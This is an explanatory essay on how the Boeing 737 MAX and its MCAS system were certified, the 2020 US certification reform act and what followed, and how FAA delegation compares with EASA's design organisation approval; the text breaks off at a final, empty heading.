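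Boeing was relying on pilots to respond correctly almost every time. Suppose that MCAS activates when it shouldn't once in 100,000 flight hours, the usual limit for a major failure, and that any crew who respond badly will crash. To keep crashes from this cause below one per billion flight hours, fewer than one crew in 10,000 could respond badly. Nobody had evidence that crews were nearly that reliable when several alarms were going off. If one crew in 100 responded badly, there would be 100 crashes per billion hours. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no methods for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification still did not require them.

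In September 2019 the board sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the agency to:

- require Boeing to redo those MAX safety assessments that assumed immediate and correct action by pilots, taking account of every alert the crew might face, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed;
- require the same of the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners;
- tell foreign regulators about the problem, so that they could check their own processes;
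- develop robust methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
- write those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already allowed;
- develop design standards for systems that help pilots diagnose a failure when several alerts sound at once;
- require airliners to have such systems.

Six of the seven recommendations apply beyond the MAX, which seems right, because Boeing had used the same assumptions on all its models and they were consistent with the FAA's own guidance. The board worked from preliminary accident reports and did not propose a more realistic reaction time. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. He described a gap between the certification assumptions and how these crews responded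 to several simultaneous alarms.

### The documents Boeing did not update

Revision C of Boeing's MCAS requirements contained only the high-speed values. Revision D, in March 2016, added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the system safety assessment stopped at Revision C, and saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after that revision. Boeing had also not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function.

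Boeing said that high speed remained the critical case, so adding low speeds did not require a new assessment. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a motion simulator after the redesign, and they concluded that the grades should stay the same. Updating the documents therefore looks like a weak remedy on its own, because a revised assessment that still assumed pilots would respond within four seconds would probably have reached the same grades. But anyone who read it would have seen the 2.5-degree limit.

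Boeing also decided that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft fully to trim after each. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations the control column became too heavy to move.

Another analysis, of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft, had a subtler flaw: for the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But a catastrophic double failure is tolerable only because it is so rare, and a single false reading is much more common. MCAS had made that single failure much more dangerous, but Boeing's engineers had no occasion to notice because under its method the worse case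 already covered the milder one.

The FAA was badly placed to catch these flaws. It received the hazard assessment only as a summary, too late to influence the design, while the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" of MCAS's extension to low speed, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. That may well be true, but someone who hears in a briefing that a function now covers more of the flight still doesn't learn how far it can move the stabilizer or how the analysis treats a faulty sensor.

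### A new function on an old aircraft

Section 21.101 of the FAA's regulations, known as the Changed Product Rule, let Boeing keep older standards for unchanged parts of the MAX. The rule requires a change and the areas it affects to meet current standards, unless the change is not significant or compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked well for separate, self-contained changes but poorly for changes that interact. MCAS shows the problem unusually clearly. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so under the rule they were an unchanged area. But MCAS could now move the stabilizer in response to their readings. Panel members recommended that the FAA look at areas "affecting a change" as well as those the change affects.

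The rule also let Boeing avoid parts of the newest standard for cockpit alerts. Boeing argued that the MAX should resemble the NG because differences might confuse pilots who moved from one to the other. This is reasonable for pilots with long experience of the NG, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the newer rule on designing equipment around its crew, so nobody designed human factors tests for it.

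A large enough change to an aircraft requires a new type certificate, with a fresh examination of the whole aircraft. The FAA's guidance on when that applies focuses on major structural changes and does not count new software, or a new role for the pilots, as "substantial". FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative.

The scrutiny MCAS received depended partly on how Boeing described it. The 737 already had a speed trim system, which also moves the stabilizer automatically, and MCAS was technically part of it. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only within the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. One of Boeing's authorized representatives, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed.

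Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had never hidden MCAS, and had repeatedly told regulators and customers about it by name and described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing disclosed the function and that the description was technically accurate, but they object to Boeing's motive, which is fairly plain from the minutes of the meeting. Some of Boeing's engineers may also have sincerely believed that MCAS was not new because the tanker already had it, but the tanker's version had much stronger safeguards.

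The label affected the analysis as well as the FAA's attention. Boeing adapted the NG's hazard reports for the speed trim system instead of starting a new one for MCAS. MCAS also became part of a single-channel system, without the cross-checking between sensors that might have caught a false reading. Boeing dropped a cockpit light that would have told pilots when MCAS had failed, because it folded that warning into the existing speed trim light.

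When a design has an unusual feature, the FAA can open an "issue paper", a formal record in which the agency and the manufacturer settle how to show that the feature is safe. They produced 88 for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper on it. The members also believed that this paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, leaving pilots unable to raise the nose with the column alone.

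## What did the 2020 reform act change, and what has happened since?

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by passing the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) as part of a large spending law. By then the MAX was flying again. The FAA had cleared it in November, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once per event. The act therefore dealt mostly with the certification system. Some provisions took effect directly, while others set deadlines for the FAA to act, with mixed results.

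| Reform | Date set in the act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on Boeing's ODA | January 2021 | The FAA appointed it in January 2023 |
| FAA approval of each new unit member | January 2022 | The FAA issued its policy in October 2021 |
| New rule on system safety assessments | December 2022 | The FAA rewrote its general system safety rule in August 2024 |
| Modern cockpit alerts on newly certified airliners | December 2022 | Congress exempted aircraft already in the queue |
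| Safety management rule for manufacturers | January 2023 | The FAA published it in April 2024 |
| New process for amending old type certificates | December 2023 | Apparently unfinished |

### Who may act for the FAA

The FAA must now individually approve each person whom an aircraft, engine or propeller maker selects for its ODA unit. It must decide within 30 days and can withdraw its approval at any time. Congress barred the agency from delegating these approvals back to the companies, and required it to check the qualifications of people already in airliner makers' units.

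The act also requires the FAA to assign advisers to unit members who make findings of compliance at the makers of large airliners and their engines. Neither the agency nor the company may stop a unit member from talking to FAA staff. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability Section-by-Section Summary* describes both changes as restoring features of the older system of Designated Engineering Representatives.

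These provisions respond to what happened in 2016, when a representative's worries about MCAS stayed inside Boeing. They do not require anyone to raise such worries, though, because Congress made unit members report interference but not technical doubts.

Interference, which the industry usually calls undue pressure, means a company pressuring a representative to reach a convenient answer. The act makes it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers, who can be fined personally. The definition covers harassment, threats, and giving a representative other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA. Except for conflicting duties, the conduct must be "blatant or egregious" to count, so the ban would probably not cover a manager who quietly gives a stubborn representative a poor rating. A representative who suffers interference reports it to a company office, which investigates and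 then informs the FAA.

Congress also limited what the FAA may delegate. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates a compliance finding on that feature or the review of its system safety assessment. Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation in a wind-up turn as hazardous, so this limit would have applied even under Boeing's own analysis, and the FAA would have had to check the assumption that pilots respond in four seconds.

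It is less clear that the FAA would have rejected that assumption, since the figure came from its own guidance. The limit also has two gaps. The FAA can skip the check for any task it considers routine, and a feature that a company wrongly grades as only major may never be checked.

Once the FAA has validated the assumptions, it can delegate the work as before. Congress kept ODA and the general power to delegate on which it rests. It did not cap how much work companies could do or move compliance findings back into the agency. The main thing it abolished was the provision, in laws of 2003 and 2012, for "certified design and production" organisations. The FAA had never used this power, which, according to Cantwell's office, would have let it withdraw further from certification.

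The act also sets a low minimum for audits, requiring the FAA to audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years. The agency now conducts continuing checks over one to four years, which goes well beyond what Congress required.

### What a manufacturer must tell the FAA

The new disclosure rules cover systems like MCAS. An applicant for a new or amended airliner type certificate must describe any system that moves the flight controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The applicant must also disclose any handling quality that would break certification rules if software did not correct it. Neither duty depends on how severe the company judges a failure to be, so both are harder to avoid than the limit on delegation.

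The rest of the act's disclosure section covers the ways in which knowledge of MCAS went astray:

- The company must submit system safety assessments for these functions and report any later finding or design change that would materially alter what it submitted. The FAA would therefore have been entitled to a corrected analysis when MCAS went from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.
- The FAA must reassess systems at several milestones to see whether changes have made them novel or unusual.
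- The flight manuals must describe such systems and tell crews what to do when they fail. Boeing could no longer ask to leave MCAS out.
- A company amending an old certificate must list all its new and changed systems in one document at the start.

The FAA can fine a company up to a million dollars for each knowing violation. That is small next to the cost of an airliner programme, and proving that a company knew what it was withholding is hard when the information is spread across departments. Making disclosure a clear legal duty may be a stronger incentive, because it is now awkward for an engineer to argue in a meeting that the FAA need not be told something.

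The act also protects employees of aircraft manufacturers, and of their contractors and suppliers, from being fired or punished for reporting safety violations, much as airline employees were already protected. It requires companies that design and build aircraft to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and acting on them. The FAA had required such systems of airlines but not of manufacturers. A manufacturer's system must include a confidential channel for employees' concerns, and a way for airlines and pilots to tell the company when its assumptions about how people operate the aircraft prove wrong.

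In April 2024, when the FAA was more than a year late with the rule, Cantwell told the Senate Commerce Committee that the country needed "a real SMS with teeth". The agency published the rule later that month. Boeing had already adopted an SMS voluntarily, and the expert panel described below examined how well it worked as one of its main subjects.

### Pilots' reactions and cockpit alarms

Congress addressed the four-second assumption twice. It required the FAA to write rules under which a company amending a certificate must assess each significant design change using "realistic pilot response times", update the assessment when the design changes again, and give the agency the underlying data and assumptions. FAA staff must review the result. The general system safety rule that the agency finished in 2024 partly overlaps with these requirements, though it is less clear how far it settles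 the question of reaction times.

Separately, the act bars the FAA from issuing any new or amended airliner certificate unless the applicant has based its assumptions about pilots' reaction times on test data or other technical evidence. But the ban begins only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review's recommendations, and Congress let the FAA decide which recommendations deserved regulations. The provision that most directly addresses Boeing's mistake therefore depends on further action by the FAA, whose guidance had encouraged that mistake.

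From 27 December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to do first. The rule responded to the several alarms that the accident crews had faced at once. The deadline became a problem because Boeing had not yet won approval for the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and the 737-10, and neither had such a system.

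Congress changed the law that same month. As the FAA explains in *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the ban now covers only aircraft whose manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which exempts both models. In exchange, the whole MAX family must get an "enhanced angle-of-attack system", which adds a calculated value as a check on the physical sensors, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

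The compromise is defensible because it keeps the cockpit similar to those of other 737s, which many MAX pilots also fly, and deals with the false warnings that a broken sensor sets off. Boeing's deputy chief pilot for the 737, Bill Quashnock, said in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that a pilot with an angle-of-attack problem previously had to run through "an extensive checklist". But the new MAX models still lack the full alerting system that Congress had wanted, and the improvements come slowly. The deadlines run only from the date the FAA certified the 737-10. New MAX aircraft need both improvements from October 2027 and those already in service from October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

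### Changes inside the FAA

Congress also addressed the complaint that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Engineers and companies can now appeal a certification decision through a formal process that ends in a written ruling. Senior officials may not discuss the dispute privately with the company unless they disclose the contact. The FAA must also run a confidential reporting programme for its engineers and inspectors and may no longer pay staff bonuses for meeting certification schedules.

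For each new airliner type, the agency must convene a team of experts, which may include people from NASA or the Air Force, to advise on which findings to retain rather than delegate. It must answer each of the team's recommendations in writing. The law requires these teams when a company applies for a type certificate, so an amendment like the MAX's may not get one.

Some of the changes required money and staff, and Congress authorised 27 million dollars a year for three years to recruit and keep technical employees. That would pay for only a small share of the people needed to replace the thousands of designees the agency relies on. In 2021 the FAA moved its ODA office to report directly to the agency's head of aviation safety.

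At a Senate hearing in early 2023, the acting head of the FAA, Billy Nolen, said the agency had met more than 60 percent of the act's requirements, according to AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*. Senators complained about the pace, particularly of a review of the agency's workforce. The percentage also gives equal weight to a briefing to Congress and a new design rule, and progress on the design rules was slower.

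### The expert panel of 2024

The act ordered an outside review of every company with an ODA for designing and building airliners, which in practice meant Boeing's commercial aircraft business. Congress specified a panel of 24 people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers with ODAs, along with independent engineers and a lawyer. The panel could enter Boeing's premises, read its unredacted records and interview its staff. It needed the support of at least 10 members to publish a finding and at least 18 to publish a recommendation, so its recommendations had broad support among groups that often disagree.

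The panel first met in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews, meeting employees at six company sites. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* assesses Boeing against five features of a good safety culture drawn from the work of psychologist James Reason, two of which are that people report problems and that the organisation treats them fairly when they do.

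The panel saw a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. On paper, the company's safety management system followed international standards, but the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, so many employees did not understand their part in it. The panel also criticised Boeing for giving little weight to human factors (the study of how people interact with machines) and for giving pilots little say in design. This is a bad sign five years after the MAX crashes, because Boeing's errors about MCAS were largely errors about what pilots would notice and do.

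The panel's findings on independence were mixed. Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, which reduced the chances for interference and retaliation, and its messages to staff about independence were effective. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide whom Boeing furloughs when work is short. The panel thought this affected how well representatives could do their delegated work, and some of the people it interviewed doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect them.

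This is good evidence of mistrust and of an opening for retaliation. It is weaker evidence of how often retaliation happens, and it does not show whether any particular finding of compliance was wrong. Congress had asked the panel to examine culture and organisation, not specific accidents. The problem the panel identified is also difficult to remove, because a company that employs its representatives has to decide what to pay them, and retaliation through pay is much easier to disguise than a threat.

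The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In September 2024 the FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all of them and was tracking their completion. Congress had empowered the FAA to limit, suspend or end Boeing's ODA after reading the report, but the agency renewed it in 2025.

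### The door plug

While the panel was finishing its work, a different part of the system failed. On 5 January 2024, as AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* recounts, a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The plug fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The nearly new Alaska Airlines aircraft was still climbing, and the crew landed it safely with no deaths.

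The NTSB found that Boeing factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the opening, so nobody inspected the plug afterwards. In its final report in June 2025, the board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and criticised the FAA for ineffective oversight of known problems with Boeing's records.

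Unlike MCAS, the Alaska blowout was a production failure. The approved design included the bolts, but the aircraft left the factory without them. The FAA was still issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate at the time, and its final check did not catch the problem because the cabin wall already hid the missing bolts.

The FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of the same type until airlines had inspected them, and increased its inspections at Boeing's factories. It also capped MAX production at 38 a month, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The cap was a strong measure because aircraft makers earn most of their money on delivery, but a strike and the investigations kept output well below 38 a month for much of that year.

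In September 2025 the FAA sought $3.1 million in fines for violations it said took place between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a MAX that the member thought did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. If that is right, the 2020 ban on interference did not prevent this case, though the unit member evidently judged correctly and the FAA did find out. Whether such episodes show a fault in delegation itself is a separate question.

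### Boeing gets the final signature back

The FAA withdrew Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019 and for finished 787s in 2022, the second time because of poor production quality. Boeing later regained this right. Throughout, it kept its ODA, under which its representatives also make findings about designs. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the ODA for three years from 1 June.

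On 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and see whether employees could report problems without fear. After eight months of comparable results, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority over certificates for both models on 20 July 2026.

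The arrangement was a reasonable test of whether it mattered who signed the certificates, but a weaker test of how Boeing will behave later, because the company knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that it stood to regain the authority if they looked good. The door plug strengthens the argument for moving inspectors, since an inspector on the assembly line has some chance of noticing that a plug is open with no paperwork, while one at the end has almost none. The benefit depends on the FAA keeping those inspectors on the factory floor once Boeing is signing every certificate. The agency has also relaxed some of its production caps, according to Semafor.

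### The last two MAX models

The 737-7 first flew in March 2018, before either crash, and the FAA certified it on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting, the areas where the original MAX review failed. The FAA required updates to the flight control software and the alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

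The anti-ice system is a useful comparison with MCAS. In rare conditions it could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure unless the pilots switched it off in time. Boeing first asked for a temporary exemption, which would have left pilots to manage the hazard. It withdrew the request in January 2024, a few weeks after the door plug accident, and then redesigned the system. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) says the company will put the new version into all MAX models and retrofit those in service. Getting Boeing to make this change took both the regulator's process and outside pressure, including from senators.

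The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, its test programme included nearly 1,000 flights, and it was the first commercial aircraft the FAA certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. The two approvals are the best available sign that the FAA now does more of the critical design work itself. But they came after years of delay and intense attention from Congress, and the agency may not apply the same effort to an ordinary project by a manufacturer with a better reputation.

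### Amending old designs

Both approvals were amendments to an existing type certificate, as the original MAX's had been. Congress had told the FAA to rewrite the process for such amendments, including the Changed Product Rule, which let Boeing treat the angle-of-attack sensors as an unchanged area. The new process had to evaluate changes at the level of the whole aircraft and set objective tests for when a change is "significant" or "substantial". The FAA also had to decide how far certain features should rule out an amendment. These included a revised flight control system, and software that keeps an aircraft stable when earlier versions did not need it.

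That list could have forced a company in Boeing's position to apply for a new certificate, but Congress let the FAA decide how much weight to give each feature. It also asked the agency only to consider an age limit on certificates. The deadline for the whole package passed in December 2023. International coordination probably explains part of the delay. Congress wanted the FAA to work out its policy with regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil, and a manufacturer would otherwise face different tests for the same aircraft in each market.

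Congress's 2024 FAA reauthorization bill renewed parts of the 2020 act, promoted sharing of good practices among companies with ODAs, and called for another independent study of type certification.

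## How does Europe's approval of design organisations differ?

The European Union also leaves most of the checking of a new design to the manufacturer's own engineers, but gives them a different legal role. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU and a few other countries, approves the company's whole system for designing aircraft and checking its own work, then decides how much of that work to verify. It doesn't appoint people inside the company to make findings on the agency's behalf.

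### Approving the company

EASA calls its approval of a design company a Design Organisation Approval (DOA). A company that wants to certify an airliner normally uses a DOA to show that it is capable of the work, although EASA accepts other evidence from some applicants. EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* sets out the rules and the agency's guidance on them. The rules are part of Part 21, the EU's regulation on aircraft certification. The company must have a design assurance system (the people and procedures that give confidence that its designs comply), and the head of the design organisation must be accountable for it.

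A design organisation nominates compliance verification engineers, normally one for each technical subject, to check and sign the documents showing that a design complies, including test plans and data. A verification engineer must not have created the data. This independence is limited, since the engineer has the same employer as the people who created it and may work alongside them.

A separate office, usually called the Office of Airworthiness, handles the company's dealings with EASA and makes sure the compliance documents are complete. An independent monitoring function audits whether the organisation follows its procedures and whether those procedures are adequate. Its staff may not audit work they take part in, but they may help other departments write procedures and plan corrections, according to EASA's *How long does it take to obtain a design organisation approval (DOA)?*, and they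 report to the head of the design organisation. Like the FAA's audits of a company unit, this monitoring is better at showing that a check took place than that the checker was right.

At the end of a project, the head of the design organisation, or someone they authorise, signs a declaration that the design complies. Under the guidance, the signature confirms that the company followed the procedures in its handbook, which describes its organisation and methods. EASA holds a copy of the handbook. The signatory is a senior person, but they are vouching for a process and can't have checked thousands of pages of analysis.

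An approved company also has privileges under Part 21, which let it take some decisions without asking EASA. It can classify changes to a certified design as major or minor, approve the minor ones, approve certain major repairs and issue some permits for test flights. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) extended the privileges to some major changes, but only those of little novelty and only for companies that had already handled similar changes well with EASA involved.

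The right to classify changes is probably the most important of these privileges, because it affects whether EASA examines a change at all. The company must record its reasons, and EASA can sample the records. The risk is that the company sincerely but wrongly classifies a change as minor. The US limit on delegation leaves much the same risk.

### Whose judgement the signature records

US law requires the FAA to find that a design complies, and as the Special Committee explained, it must do so through its own staff or people it authorises. When one of Boeing's authorized representatives signs a finding of compliance, the finding is legally the FAA's. In Europe, the company declares compliance in its own name, and its verification engineers' signatures don't count as EASA's findings. EASA decides how much of the evidence to verify before it issues the certificate. If it chooses not to examine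 some part of the design, nobody makes a finding about that part on the government's behalf.

This distinction is exact for the declaration of compliance but less clear elsewhere. In EASA's guidance, the Office of Airworthiness approves certain documents for aircraft already in service, such as service bulletins, "on behalf of EASA".

The European arrangement is more candid, because no engineer has to represent the government while a manufacturer decides his or her pay, and anyone reading a European declaration knows that it is the manufacturer's own claim. Under the American arrangement, an engineer whose manager wants a convenient answer can point to a public duty. The 2020 reforms support that duty by banning interference and requiring the FAA to approve each new unit member. EASA reviews the qualifications of a design organisation's senior managers, but for verification engineers it requires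 only that the company have a sound system for selecting and training them. The American rules now seem to protect an engineer under pressure somewhat better, at least on paper.

The daily work is similar in both systems. One employee prepares the evidence, another at the same company reviews it, and the regulator examines a selection. The FAA has also moved slightly towards the European model by letting companies skip the representative's approval on some low-risk matters.

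### How EASA decides what to check

EASA's method for choosing what to verify, which it calls its "level of involvement", dates from 2019, two years after the MAX's approval. The company divides its certification programme into groups of related tests and analyses and proposes how closely EASA should examine each group. EASA then decides. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* describes three steps:

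1. EASA estimates how likely it is that the company has failed to notice a breach of the rules. This depends on whether the item is novel, whether it is complex, and how well the company has performed in audits and on earlier projects.
2. EASA asks whether such a breach would be critical. It would be if, for example, a failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or if the item appreciably affects the pilots' displays, controls, alerts or procedures. The two answers together give a risk class from 1 to 4.
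3. The class indicates how much EASA verifies. In class 1 it verifies nothing. In class 2 it typically reviews a small part of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3 it reviews a large amount of data and attends some tests, and in class 4 it also interprets test results in detail and attends many tests.

Combining the first two steps gives these classes for a critical item:

| Company's record | Neither novel nor complex | Either novel or complex | Both novel and complex |
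|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low or unknown | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An item that isn't critical falls one class lower, unless it is already in class 1. EASA can raise or lower the class if it records its reasons, and it can review any of the company's data whatever the class. It also samples old project files when it inspects the company.

### MCAS as an illustration

Suppose a European manufacturer had designed MCAS and submitted it under the 2019 rules. This is only an illustration, because the rules came later and EASA had a different role in approving a Boeing aircraft.

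Boeing itself classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in a wind-up turn as hazardous, so the system would have counted as critical. It should also have counted as complex, because EASA's examples of complexity include an analysis that is sensitive to its assumptions and might leave only a small margin of safety. Boeing's analysis fits that description because it relied on pilots responding within four seconds.

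Whether MCAS was novel is more debatable. EASA's examples of novelty include new functions, unusual uses and new interactions between systems, which could cover MCAS's use of the stabilizer to change how the control column felt. But EASA also considers whether a technology is new to the applicant, and Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on its tanker. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the MAX's version should have counted as novel anyway, because its function and implementation differed in important ways from the tanker's. EASA's guidance would probably support the panel, since it reduces scrutiny of a reused item only if the design, operation and installation are basically the same.

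A manufacturer with a high rating that described MCAS as novel and complex would therefore be in class 3, and EASA would review a large amount of the data. One with a medium rating would be in class 4. But if the manufacturer presented MCAS as a simple addition to the existing speed trim system, and EASA accepted that, a high rating would put it in class 1 and EASA would verify nothing. Boeing's staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders this way in 2013. A good record also lowers the class however the manufacturer describes the system. This is a sensible way to allocate EASA's engineers, but it gives the least protection against a respected company's first serious mistake.

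Two other provisions make EASA less dependent on the description. Under one, EASA must by default be involved, whatever the risk class, when a company uses flight or simulator tests to classify failures that affect how an aircraft handles. Boeing used simulator tests to classify MCAS failures, so EASA's staff would have taken part in the classification, on which the rest of the analysis depended. This provision is the most likely to have helped. It might still have failed if the tests had left out the other alarms, as Boeing's did, or if EASA's staff had accepted the four-second assumption that the FAA's guidance allowed.

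The company must also report events that might change EASA's level of involvement, and EASA must revise that level if new information appreciably alters the risk. Boeing's expansion of MCAS in March 2016 ought to qualify as such an event. But Boeing held that high speed was still the critical case, and a company that believed this might have seen nothing to report.

### The two systems compared

In both systems the company pays its own checkers, but in Europe a company that applies for a DOA also pays EASA fees for investigating it.

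| | United States: ODA | European Union: DOA |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The company, but the FAA must approve each new unit member at aircraft and engine makers | The company, through a selection system that it must show to EASA |
| Whom does the checker represent? | The FAA | The company |
| Who pays? | The company pays the checkers, and Congress funds the FAA's staff | The company pays the checkers and EASA's investigation fees |
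| What does the regulator see? | The items it retains, audits of the unit and, since 2020, mandatory disclosures about systems like MCAS | The items it chooses from the certification programme, with a right to review any other compliance data |
| What triggers closer review? | Poor performance, inexperience, critical or subjective areas and, since 2020, assumptions about pilots behind hazardous or catastrophic failures | Novelty, complexity, criticality and the company's record |
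| What sanction exists? | The FAA can withdraw delegated authority and seek fines | EASA can limit, suspend or revoke the approval |

The sanctions differ more than the table suggests. Boeing could still apply for certificates if the FAA ended its ODA, and the FAA would have to find the staff to do the unit's work. A manufacturer whose DOA was revoked by EASA would lose its usual proof that it is fit to design aircraft. That penalty is much heavier, which may make it hard to use against a large company. In less serious cases, EASA notifies the company of a finding, and the company must identify the root cause and correct it within an agreed period.

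A DOA also has no expiry date, whereas the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in 2025 for only three years. With a renewal date, the regulator must at least decide whether it still trusts the company.

### EASA's approval of the MAX in 2017

EASA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. People who regard the European system as safer can explain this partly by EASA's role. Boeing is an American manufacturer, so the FAA was the primary authority, and EASA validated the FAA's work under an agreement between the United States and the EU. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement, in force since 2011, had progressively reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved.

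According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency concentrated on the main new features it knew of and on areas where European and American rules differed. It looked closely at the new engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to EASA as novel or critical. EASA then approved the longer 737-9 in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash.

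DOA did not govern Boeing's work on the MAX, so the 2017 approval is poor evidence about DOA. It more strongly supports the view that a second regulator adds little protection when it chooses what to examine based on what the first regulator and the manufacturer consider important.

Missing information doesn't explain everything the regulators overlooked, though. Before 2017, EASA had examined how Boeing applied the rules on electrical wiring. After the crashes, it discovered that the wires carrying commands to the MAX's stabilizer were not physically separated as the rules required, so a failure in one bundle could have moved the stabilizer without a command. Both regulators had missed this breach of an existing rule, which had nothing to do with MCAS.

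The regulators also didn't have a broader analysis that might have exposed the problem with MCAS. Boeing's certification plan included a list of hazards for the whole aircraft, but not the aircraft safety assessment, a later analysis that also covers the whole aircraft. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review heard that the "certification authorities" had agreed to leave it out, but the only record they found was the authorities' acceptance of the plan. The panel didn't say whether EASA was one of these authorities.

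### EASA's review after the crashes

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. Wings Magazine lists the four conditions EASA then set for the aircraft's return: investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to finish its own wider review of the design, and crews had to be adequately trained.

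The wider review covered the flight controls and every system connected with them, including the autopilot, the displays and the alerts. This scope annoyed Boeing and some US officials, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021). The review produced several findings that went beyond the accidents:

- EASA's flight tests confirmed that the MAX stayed stable without MCAS. Boeing needed the function to comply fully with the rules on handling near a stall, but the aircraft could fly and land safely if it stopped working.
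- EASA reviewed the hazard assessments for six systems. It found no unsafe condition, but it questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice.
- When EASA's pilots tried out combinations of failures in Boeing's simulator, some results differed from those that Boeing's documents predicted.
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise certain autopilot problems within half a second, and could not justify the figure. EASA used one second and raised the minimum height for using the autopilot accordingly.
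- Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect a type of high-precision approach. EASA ran its own simulator tests and, when the results fell short, prohibited the MAX from flying such approaches.

EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods on MCAS were "not an isolated case". The half-second figure supports this, since it is the same kind of error as the four-second assumption, in a different system. EASA also got Boeing to agree to make the aircraft less vulnerable to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, and Congress made this kind of improvement compulsory almost two years later.

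EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Ky said that the agency had done its own flight and simulator tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us". EASA recorded one exception, a failure case in which it had relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. A French victims' group, Solidarity and Justice, still called the decision "premature, inappropriate and even dangerous", according to Claims Journal.

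### Whether the European model is safer

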